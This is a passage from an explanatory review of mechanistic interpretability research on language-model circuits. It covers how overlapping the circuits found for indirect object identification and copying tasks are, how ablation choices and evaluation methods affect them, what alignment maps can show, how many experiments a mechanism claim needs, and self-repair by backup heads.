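| Circuit 2 | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 of their 2,351 distinct edges, or 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, though Chen and colleagues call the circuits' overlap close to chance. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other benchmarks, most of which test grammar, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Margaret is describing". Those pairs overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

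Without the overlap penalty, two searches from different random starting points produced IOI circuits with 18.5% overlap. Penalizing overlap is a fair way to test whether very different circuits exist, but the 4.1% overlap found with the penalty isn't an estimate of how different two circuits usually are.

The circuits also differ much less in their components than in their edges, the connections between components. Each uses about 70% of the model's components, and roughly four-fifths of the components in circuit 1 are also in circuit 2. Removing a whole attention head would therefore often damage both circuits.

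The last column of the table is stronger evidence against the two circuits being independent routes. Removing circuit 1 leaves 1,193 of circuit 2's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. In network C from the first section, by contrast, either half can do the task when the other is removed. Circuits 1 and 2 may both need some of the 96 edges they share, or the thousands of other edges that remain on may interfere with circuit 2.

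The search was very unlikely to find a pair like the two halves of C, because the completeness term penalizes any circuit the model doesn't need for the task, and C can still perform the task with either half removed.

### A core of three edges

Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search 20 times. Without the overlap penalty, only 20 of the 6,560 edges found in at least one circuit appeared in all 20 circuits. With the penalty, 11 of 7,382 did. They conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a common core.

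That conclusion seems too strong. Each circuit uses about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random circuits would almost certainly have no edge common to all. The number of shared edges also stopped falling in the runs with the penalty, staying at 11 from the 16th run on. The total number of edges used would keep growing even if every circuit consisted of the same 11 important edges and about 900 that did little. Something close to this may be happening, because a circuit of only those 11 edges gets over 90% of the answers right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the extra edges may be noise.

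They then searched within the 11 edges and found three that are enough for 86.7% accuracy with every other edge turned off. These form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to one attention head near the end of the model, then to the output. It is odd to find this head at the core of an IOI circuit, because it is one of the two that Wang and colleagues had found make the right answer less likely.

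One possible explanation is that the head lowers the score of every name it attends to. The chain supplies the identity of each word but no information about which words to attend to, so the head should spread its attention evenly over the sentence. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. This would be a different method from the one Wang and colleagues described, and it might work only when the rest of the model is off.

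Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable, because removing any one from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. But removing any two drops accuracy to about 31%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model usually picks the wrong name. It's unclear why the second removal lowers accuracy so much, since removing one edge already breaks the chain. The edges must affect the full model in some way that the chain alone doesn't explain.

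Other tests suggest that the three edges matter together. Deleting them from the 20 circuits found with the overlap penalty reduced average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers barred the search from using the three edges, it found no circuit that performed the whole task with more than 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues found accurate circuits without the core once they split IOI into two tasks by the order of the names. In one, the repeated name comes second, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the other, it comes first, as in "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". They conclude that the core looks essential only when researchers treat IOI as one task.

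However, splitting the task makes it much easier, because the answer is always the first name in one set of sentences and the second name in the other. A circuit for either set could get every answer right by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name occurred twice. So these circuits aren't good evidence that GPT-2 small can do IOI without the core.

### How much depends on the search?

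Chen and colleagues also tried a method called Edge Pruning with two targets. One was for the circuit to get the right name, and the other was for it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

| What the circuit had to match | Smallest overlap between two circuits | Edges in every circuit | Average number of edges | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right name | 0.064 | 35 | 320 | 98.7% |
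| The full output | 0.340 | 226 | 499 | 97.0% |

The circuits that match the full output are larger, but their size doesn't explain the difference, since two random circuits of 499 edges each would share only about eight.

Chen and colleagues think that the second target makes the circuits look more consistent than they are, because it keeps edges irrelevant to choosing between the two names. This is plausible, since a circuit that matches the full output also has to rate, for instance, a name as likelier than a verb after "gave a drink to". But the IOI accuracy test is very lenient. A circuit passes if it scores "Mary" above "John", even if it scores "banana" above both. Some of the variety among circuits probably consists of different ways to pass this test while getting the rest of the output wrong. Circuits still vary under the stricter target, where the least similar pair shares only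 about a third of its edges.

The circuit a search finds can also depend on the order in which it tests edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which works backward from the output and deletes an edge whenever this barely changes the model's predictions. The order in which ACDC tests the heads within a layer is arbitrary, and when Chen and colleagues changed it, they got different circuits for IOI.

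Conmy and colleagues built a toy transformer in which an MLP block computes an OR of two attention heads, so either head is enough. The search method ACDC deletes the connection to whichever head it tests first, because the other head is sufficient, and then has to keep the other. Of two more search methods, one found a single head and the other found neither. A search that returns a single circuit is therefore weak evidence that there is only one. Two searches may also return different circuits because each found a different half of the same OR.

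The type of ablation also made a large difference. When Chen and colleagues replaced deleted edges' signals with those from other inputs, 174 of the 608 edges that ACDC included in any circuit (29%) appeared in every circuit. When they used zeros, only 302 of 6,951 (4%) did. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that even the correct circuit can depend on the ablation. In transformers whose weights were compiled from a known program, the two types of ablation required different edges.

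A third method, which estimates the importance of all edges at once, gave different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the sentences. Its circuits performed rather poorly on IOI, so these differences are better evidence about the method than about GPT-2. Other input choices can matter too, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares 75 circuits extracted under different input conditions.

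### Should we expect circuits with little overlap?

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that such circuits should exist, using the fact that a transformer's components add their outputs together in the residual stream.

Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the score of the right answer. There are 15 ways to choose two edges but only nine possible totals, from 3 to 11, so some choices must give the same total. For example, 1 + 6, 2 + 5 and 3 + 4 all give 7, and no two of these pairs share an edge.

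In the general version, each circuit keeps s of the model's E edges, no edge changes any score by more than B, and there are D scores in total across all the test sentences. If we round each score to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of different results is at most

$$K=\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}.$$

If there are more than K circuits of size s, at least two must give the same rounded result. To guarantee that two of these have little overlap, the argument needs a stronger condition:

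$$\binom{E}{s}\Big/K>1+V,$$

where the first term is the number of circuits of size s and V bounds how many of them overlap too much with any given one. Finally, a circuit gives the same answers as the full model if it changes every score by less than half the gap between the best answer and the runner-up.

The argument assumes that each edge contributes the same amount whichever other edges are on. This may be roughly true for small changes to a model, but these circuits switch off about 96% of its edges. A more serious gap is that the counting shows only that two circuits agree with each other, while the proof assumes that they are also close to the full model. In the example, each of the three pairs adds 7, but all six edges together add 21.

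Chen and colleagues don't check whether the counting condition holds for GPT-2 small. The simplified network used in the proof has one edge for each head and MLP block, or 12 × 13 = 156 edges, so it has fewer than 2¹⁵⁶ circuits of any given size. K is at least 2ᴰ, so the condition fails in that network once there are 156 scores to match, as with two names in each of 78 sentences. The experiments divided the model into many more edges, so the condition could hold with more scores. Low-overlap circuits may exist even when the condition fails, because it is sufficient but not necessary.

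The argument also suggests that the model may have one widely distributed mechanism rather than several. If hundreds of edges each add a little to the score for "Mary", many different subsets of them will add enough to produce that answer, and each search would find a different subset. Chen and colleagues favor a similar distributed view, although they describe the circuits as competing mechanisms that are all active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their experiments show what the circuits can do when the rest of the model is off, so they don't establish how much each circuit contributes when the rest is on.

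### Would the search also work in an untrained network?

Setting most of a model's signals to zero puts it in a state it never enters in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a simple example of how this can mislead. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to choose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect, so the 12 neurons seemed to matter for knowing capitals.

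Replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing them removed a steady signal that the model relied on. There was no sign that zeroing them removed information about any particular capital.

Searching for circuits in an untrained network raises a problem, because choosing which parts to keep can itself be a way of training it. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou and colleagues (2019) raised an untrained network's accuracy at reading handwritten digits from 10%, which is chance level, to 80% just by deleting some of its weights. They used information from a training run to choose which weights to delete. Ramanujan and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, then found subnetworks of random networks that performed as well as trained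 networks. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes one of these subnetworks, which matched a smaller trained network at classifying photographs although nobody had trained its weights.

If a search can build a working network out of random parts, then finding two working circuits in GPT-2 doesn't show that training produced either one. The obvious control is to scramble GPT-2's weights, run the same search with the same penalties and ablation, and test any circuits it finds on sentences the search didn't use. If the circuits from the scrambled model are as small and accurate as the originals, the originals are weak evidence of how GPT-2 does IOI.

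Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a similar control for a related method. They reasoned that a good method should find accurate subnetworks in a trained model but not in one with its weights reset to random values.

Conmy and colleagues came closest to running the control that the IOI circuits need. They scrambled the weights of a small two-layer transformer that had learned to continue repeated sequences, then searched it for circuits that reproduced the original model's output. All the methods did better on the trained model. But a search that adjusts on-off switches, like the one that found the two IOI circuits, also had some success on the scrambled model, especially when it set deleted parts to zero. ACDC had less of this problem. Conmy and colleagues concluded that the other methods were somewhat more prone than ACDC to finding circuits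 that don't exist.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) uses an easier control, comparing circuits with random ones in the same trained model. Its very small IOI circuits were more faithful than 80% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained up to about 60% of the model. This rules out chance as the explanation, but a search chooses components deliberately, so it should beat random selection even in a model with no real circuit for the task.

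Chen and colleagues report no control with an untrained network, and nobody seems to have run one on IOI with the overlap penalty. Two things suggest the search would do worse on an untrained network. Ramanujan and colleagues chose among millions of individual weights, while the IOI search has only about 32,500 switches. The search also failed to find an accurate circuit for the whole task after just three edges were removed, which shouldn't have happened if it could build an IOI circuit from almost any set of edges. Still, the control would take fairly little compute in a model as small as GPT-2, and the case for several mechanisms is much weaker without it.

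### Different neurons that change the same answer

Yavuz also studied whether removing different neurons can change a model's answer in the same way, which matters to people who edit models. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz wanted to know how many neurons had to be removed to cause this change.

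Yavuz used questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to work out that the main character is Simba and then that Scar killed Simba's father. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step, such as "Simba". Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

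Twelve neurons have only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, so he tested them all:

| Model | Questions where patching all 12 changed the answer | Of those, questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each changed it | Neurons in the smallest subset that changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 |

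The full group was rarely needed to change the answer, and in 17 of 28 cases two separate parts of it could each do so. Disturbing either part is enough to make the model go wrong, unlike the degeneracy in network C, where losing either half does no harm. The two parts therefore need not be different ways of producing the right answer.

Separate subsets were more common when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's score minus the score of the first step's answer. Separate subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 cases with a gap under 4 logits and in 4 of the 13 cases with a larger gap. He calls this finding exploratory because he chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results and because the high-confidence cases also involved different questions.

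Simple addition could account for the pattern. The neurons' effects were close to additive, though the effect of a subset was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patching each of 12 neurons reduces the gap by 0.5. If the gap is 2.8, any six neurons can change the answer, so the group splits into two halves that can each change it. If the gap is 4.2, changing the answer takes nine neurons, and any two sets of nine must share at least six. Each neuron has the same effect in both cases, but only in the first would the neurons look like two independent groups.

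Overlap between subsets could also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that only one group of neurons matters. In nine of the confident cases, any two subsets that changed the answer shared at least one neuron. But Yavuz tested only subsets of the 12 neurons he had selected, mostly for their individual effects, and the models have many thousands more.

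## How can one tell several mechanisms from several descriptions of one?

Two circuit diagrams of the same model can differ because the model computes its answer in two ways, or because two searches kept different edges from a single computation. Researchers can't tell which from the diagrams alone, so they have to intervene on the circuits and compare the results.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the problem with a network of three hidden units, each of which receives a number x. Units 1 and 2 output x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, while unit 3 always outputs x. The network's output is unit 1 minus unit 2 plus unit 3, which always equals x.

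Suppose a researcher tests only inputs between 0 and 1, where all three units output x. Deleting unit 1 or unit 3 changes the result to 0, and deleting unit 2 changes it to 2x, so a search that deletes one unit at a time will keep all three. But unit 1 alone and unit 3 alone also give the right answer, so there are three correct circuits with identical outputs on these inputs. A negative input distinguishes unit 1 from unit 3. If x is −1, unit 3 alone still gives −1, but unit 1 alone gives 0.

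Having many circuits doesn't imply having many mechanisms. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that small networks trained on simpler logic tasks collapsed to one causal pathway yet had more redundant circuits.

### Three tests on two small networks

Networks A and B from the first section both output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is on, but they compute this in different ways. A good test of whether two networks share a mechanism should tell them apart. Researchers can compare two networks' outputs, check whether their internal states are interchangeable, or damage both and compare the errors.

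Comparing outputs fails here, because A and B agree on all four intended inputs.

Their internal states are more informative:

| a | b | A's hidden units (OR, AND) | B's hidden units (a AND NOT b, b AND NOT a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A's hidden units don't record which input was on, and B's don't record whether both inputs were on or neither was. Therefore, no rule can convert either network's hidden state into the other's on every input.

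Under a looser version of this test, A's states do seem to work inside B. Suppose we subtract A's AND unit from its OR unit, put the result in B's first hidden unit and set B's second to 0. B's output unit then gives the right answer on all four inputs, but this translation has already done part of the computation, the subtraction that A's own output unit performs. This problem becomes serious in larger models.

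Deleting units distinguishes the networks most clearly. Deleting A's OR unit causes two errors, while deleting either of B's units causes only one, so the errors don't match however we pair the units. A copy of A with its units in the other order would pass this test, as it should, because its mechanism is the same. Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* gives a similar criterion for circuits in two language models: knocking out each circuit should change its model's behavior in a similar way.

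When two circuits are inside one model, a more direct test is to delete one and check whether the other still performs the task. In network C, which contains A and B side by side, each half still performs the task when the other is deleted.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou and colleagues used tests like these on circuits that looked specialized. They gave language models five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, so the correct next word was the sixth. They varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four frequency bands and a mixed control.

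They ran the search method ACDC three times in each of these five conditions, with fresh words each time. Doing this for each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, gave 75 circuits.

The models initially seemed to handle rare and common words differently. In all but the smallest model, the circuits for rarer words were larger. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones.

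However, two circuits from the same band differed almost as much as two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the variety therefore came from repeating the search. The circuits also worked well outside their own band on average. In the largest model, they scored 88% in their own band and 86% in the others, and the gap was about as small in the other four models.

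Makou and colleagues then sorted the edges by how many conditions they appeared in. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions gave only 14% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters; the smallest model did the task too poorly for a stable estimate. Edges found in a single condition produced no correct answers on their own, and only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three repeats of the search.

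The shared edges also make sense as a mechanism. They involve many of the heads that attend to the previous word and many of the *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. Together they form a well-known copying circuit. In the largest model, all 25 heads that attended to the answer in this way were in the part common to every condition.

In one experiment, adding each condition's specific edges to the common ones improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in the edges' own condition. But in every model, the gain in the edges' own condition matched the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuits. This makes the evidence less clear, because the added edges may have included some that several conditions shared, which would make the result less surprising.

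Makou and colleagues attribute the 20-point difference between the two directions in the largest model to circuit size. The circuits for rarer words are larger and contain more of the other circuits' edges. In a second task, matching a verb to its subject, the size difference was absent and the difference in transfer was reversed in four of the five models, which supports this explanation.

The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last word with the stream from a prompt in another band and checked whether the model gave the other prompt's answer. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within a band. This is limited evidence for a single mechanism, because the swap usually worked best near the end of the model, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two mechanisms that reached the answer differently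 but wrote it in the same form would also pass this test.

### Would the tests notice two mechanisms?

To check that their methods could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt indicated whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged only the copying, and removing the later MLP blocks damaged only the memorized answers. The researchers had therefore confirmed two routes in these six models before searching for any circuits.

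The same search and comparison gave a very different result from the one for word frequency:

| | Word frequency, largest Pythia model | Two rules, average of six models |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of circuits from the same condition | 0.385 | 0.789 |
| Overlap of circuits from different conditions | 0.366 | 0.211 |
| Gain in other conditions, as a share of the gain in the edges' own | 97% | −6% |

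This shows that the method can detect differences. But the two rules give different answers to the same prompt, so a circuit that can only copy was bound to fail on the memorized table. In a degenerate model, both mechanisms give the same answer. Each half of network C would transfer perfectly to the other's test inputs, because both are right on every input. Good transfer across word frequencies is therefore strong evidence against specialization by frequency but weak evidence against degeneracy.

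Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations: an unstable search, a single computation that several small circuits can reproduce, and a model with several independent pathways. Their evidence directly supports the first two, and the third remains possible. They note that testing the third would require targeted ablation of several circuits.

They found that removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the rest. A model with a complete spare route outside the circuit, such as C, should have kept answering correctly. But the model could still have a spare route that shares some essential edges with the circuit.

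### How evaluation can hide the difference

Whether two circuits look equally good depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. *Source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes a head because that head sends something useful to one later head, source-level evaluation also lets it send signals to all the other later heads.

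In the copying study, the extra edges from source-level evaluation raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. Source-level evaluation can also make different circuits look alike, because it restores edges that one circuit has and the other lacks. The two circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) that share 4.1% of their edges use mostly the same components, so a source-level comparison would miss much of the difference between them.

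Edge-level scores can also mislead. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by four search methods for tasks including IOI. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score agreed with the model's answers less often than the other.

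The researchers attribute these reversals to what they call *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs of the components inside it, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work with the replacements. When they restored selected signals from the intact model, 96 of 100 reversals disappeared. They chose these 100 for their persistence, so the figure isn't an estimate for all pairs.

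Some reversals may also be harmless, because probabilities and answers are different measures, and a tiny change in probability can flip a close decision. But the choice of ablation clearly matters. Geng and colleagues compared their own variants of a published circuit on a task about comparing years. The score ranked the worse circuit as better in 4.4% of pairs when they replaced missing signals with ones from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. A small difference in faithfulness is therefore a poor reason to call one circuit the mechanism and discard the other.

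### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Researchers who start from a candidate algorithm instead of comparing circuits need an *alignment map*, which translates the model's activations into the algorithm's variables. For example, an algorithm for IOI might have a variable for whether the names come in the order "Mary, John, Mary" or "Mary, John, John". The researcher runs the model on two sentences and replaces the part of the activations that supposedly holds this variable in one run with the same part from the other. If the model's answer changes as the algorithm's answer would, the intervention counts as a success.

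The result depends on how complicated the map is allowed to be. The simplest maps match each variable to particular neurons. Linear maps also allow weighted combinations of neurons, and a nonlinear map can itself be a neural network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The main ones are that every layer's activations identify the input exactly and that, at every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some setting of the activations. An unrestricted map can then work out the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer. This is an extreme version of the translation from A to B, in which the map did part of the computation.

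The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that it can be found in practice. So the researchers trained maps on Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters and tested them on new examples. The nonlinear maps succeeded on 100% of interventions in randomly initialized models, which can't do IOI. In the 410-million-parameter model, a nonlinear map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training.

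A good fit between a model and a proposed mechanism means little unless the researcher limits the map between them or shows that the same kind of map fails on an untrained model. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, a choice that had some empirical support in 2025. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks had done so.

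Linearity isn't a complete safeguard, though, because the translation from A to B was a simple subtraction, which is linear. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear maps can also mislead in trained networks, by linking unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable the researcher is looking for. With a somewhat more flexible map, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding such a false variable doesn't prove the real one is absent, because the model could represent it in a form the map can't capture.

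### Comparing models without explaining them

Researchers can also ask whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva call this *interpretive equivalence*. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva generate a sample. They alter components outside a model's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, to create variants of the model. They then check whether a variant's activations are closer to those of the model it came from or to those of the other model. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error.

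If both models use the same algorithm, each should be the closer one about half of the time. The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|,$$

where s is the number of times the variant was closer to its own original, out of 2n comparisons. With 20 comparisons, s = 10 gives a score of 1 and s = 20 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva built test cases with known answers from six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 transformers for each program. Four of the programs sort the list and two count. Pairs of models built from the same program scored high on similarity. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects degrees of similarity, and whether the four sorting programs count as one mechanism or four depends on the threshold one chooses.

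On IOI, the average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 models and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one consistent circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. But the families also differ in architecture and training data, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. To use the method, researchers must also have already found a circuit, so that they know which components they can safely alter.

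The definition makes sense only at a chosen level of detail. If an interpretation has to include every weight, only identical networks are equivalent. If it can be as vague as "gets the right answer" and any alignment map is allowed, all networks that get the right answer are equivalent, which is essentially the result of Sutter and colleagues. Specifying the level helps with the dispute over clock and pizza networks, which may share an algorithm at a coarse level but carry it out with different circuits.

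### How many experiments does a claim about a mechanism need?

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, worked out which claims about mechanisms a finite number of experiments can establish. They start from the *information distance*, D*. This is the average amount of evidence that one trial of the best available experiment gives against the most similar mechanism for which the claim is false. To establish a claim with an error rate of at most α, a researcher needs on average at least

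$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials.

If D* is zero, no number of trials can tell two mechanisms apart. The researchers built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs had exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. D* is therefore zero for anyone who sees only the inputs and the outputs at that delay. Recording one internal unit distinguished the networks with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduced this to about four trials.

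For claims about circuits, He and colleagues use a narrower definition than most of the studies above. They patch a set of attention heads with activations from another prompt and check whether the model gives the other prompt's answer. A set *suffices* if this works more than, say, 90% of the time. If the true rate for a set is p and the threshold is τ, the distance is

$$D^*=p\log\frac{p}{\tau}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\tau}.$$

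With a threshold of 90% and an error rate of 5%, confirming a set that works 95% of the time takes at least about 180 trials, while confirming one that works 91% of the time takes about 5,200. The number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the set's success rate and the threshold.

Researchers usually score many candidate sets on one batch of prompts and report any that pass a threshold. Picking the highest of many noisy scores favors sets that scored well by chance. When the best set's true score was half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice gave a false positive 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

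The amount of work also depends on the logical form of the claim. A researcher can show that some set of at most three heads suffices by finding one example, which He and colleagues call a witness. Showing that no set of fewer than three heads suffices requires ruling out every single head and every pair, and a model with 576 heads has 165,600 pairs.

He and colleagues tested seven chat models of 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, and registered in advance each claim and how much testing they expected it to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a small set suffices, with 32 to about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out all single heads took about 1,000 interventions per model, and ruling out all pairs took 100,000 to 300,000. They also confirmed a claim about the mechanism behind refusals of harmful requests.

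Equally accurate models turned out to have circuits of different sizes. Three models from one family could all name countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. The smallest sufficient set had exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in both the 0.5- and the 3-billion-parameter model. For IOI, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while five models with the same architecture and different random seeds needed two each. (The published IOI circuit has 26 heads because it has to perform the whole task with the rest of the model ablated.)

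These sizes are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than of different circuits. Two pairs of heads that work 91% and 89% of the time fall on opposite sides of the threshold, even if they do the same thing. With a threshold of 95%, the size in one language model went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training, and it seems unlikely that the mechanism changed twice.

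The IOI result also provides some of the best evidence for uniqueness. In each of the five models that differed only in seed, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads sufficed. This doesn't rule out a larger set that works without those two heads.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some researchers think the lack of a unique explanation matters less than it seems. Méloux and colleagues counted dozens of perfect circuits in one tiny network. They describe a pragmatic position that accepts an explanation if it helps people predict and control the model, a standard that two different explanations can both meet.

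This position has already come up in a dispute about patching. Critics pointed out that a patch can activate a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let people predict and change the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues think stating the purpose of an explanation resolves the disagreement.

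Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take a more realist view. They argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract, so it makes sense to ask how well an explanation fits a particular model. According to a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a valid explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a continuous causal chain from cause to behavior, and make predictions that could turn out false. An explanation based on a dormant pathway would fail, however useful it was, because the pathway isn't part of the causal chain in normal operation.

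A realist still needs a way to choose between explanations that pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest circuit would settle much, since a circuit with one extra unit isn't obviously wrong. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out as well as those it includes. They also raise the possibility that no evidence will be enough. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

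That comparison fits the two descriptions of network A, as a counter and as a piece of logic, but not networks A and B, which respond differently when they lose a unit. A pragmatist who wants to control a network by deleting units has to know whether it is A or B, and so asks much the same question as the realist.

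## What happens inside a model when one part is removed?

When researchers remove one part of a language model, later parts often change their own output and make up for some of the loss. This self-repair can make an important component seem unimportant. The amount of self-repair varies too much between models, components and individual words for researchers to correct for it with a fixed percentage. Models probably didn't learn self-repair as a defense against damage.

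### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues discovered self-repair while checking their IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. When they removed all three name mover heads, which copy "Mary" to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although losing these heads should have ruined the model's performance.

When the researchers traced the damaged model's answer back from the output, they found other heads doing the copying. They called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight resemble the regular name movers, two copy both names about equally, and the other two copy "John".

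McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts. When they did this to layer 18, their main example, attention layer 20 raised the score of the model's answer much more than before. They named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less after the ablation.

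### Direct and total effects

A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the score of an answer. Its *total effect* is how much ablating the component lowers the score once the rest of the model has responded. McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect on most prompts and in most layers, and the difference is the self-repair. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later components of information they might have used.

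Here is an example with invented numbers, in logits, for the margin between "Mary" and "John":

| Contribution to the margin | Intact model | Name mover removed |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 2.0 | 0 |
| Head that suppresses "Mary" | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Backup head | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Everything else | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Sum | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Margin after rescaling | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The name mover's direct effect is 2.0, but removing it causes a drop of only 0.8 because self-repair makes up the other 1.2. Weaker suppression accounts for 0.4 of that, the backup head for 0.6 and rescaling for 0.2.

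### Where the compensation comes from

Rescaling is the least interesting of the three causes. Before a model computes its logits, *layer normalization* divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a helpful head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write the change in the right answer's logit, when no other component responds, as

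$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE,$$

where S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit was 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, the first term alone adds 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the words where the head matters most. In the last attention layer of one small model, where no later component could respond, setting a helpful head to zero sometimes even raised the right answer's score.

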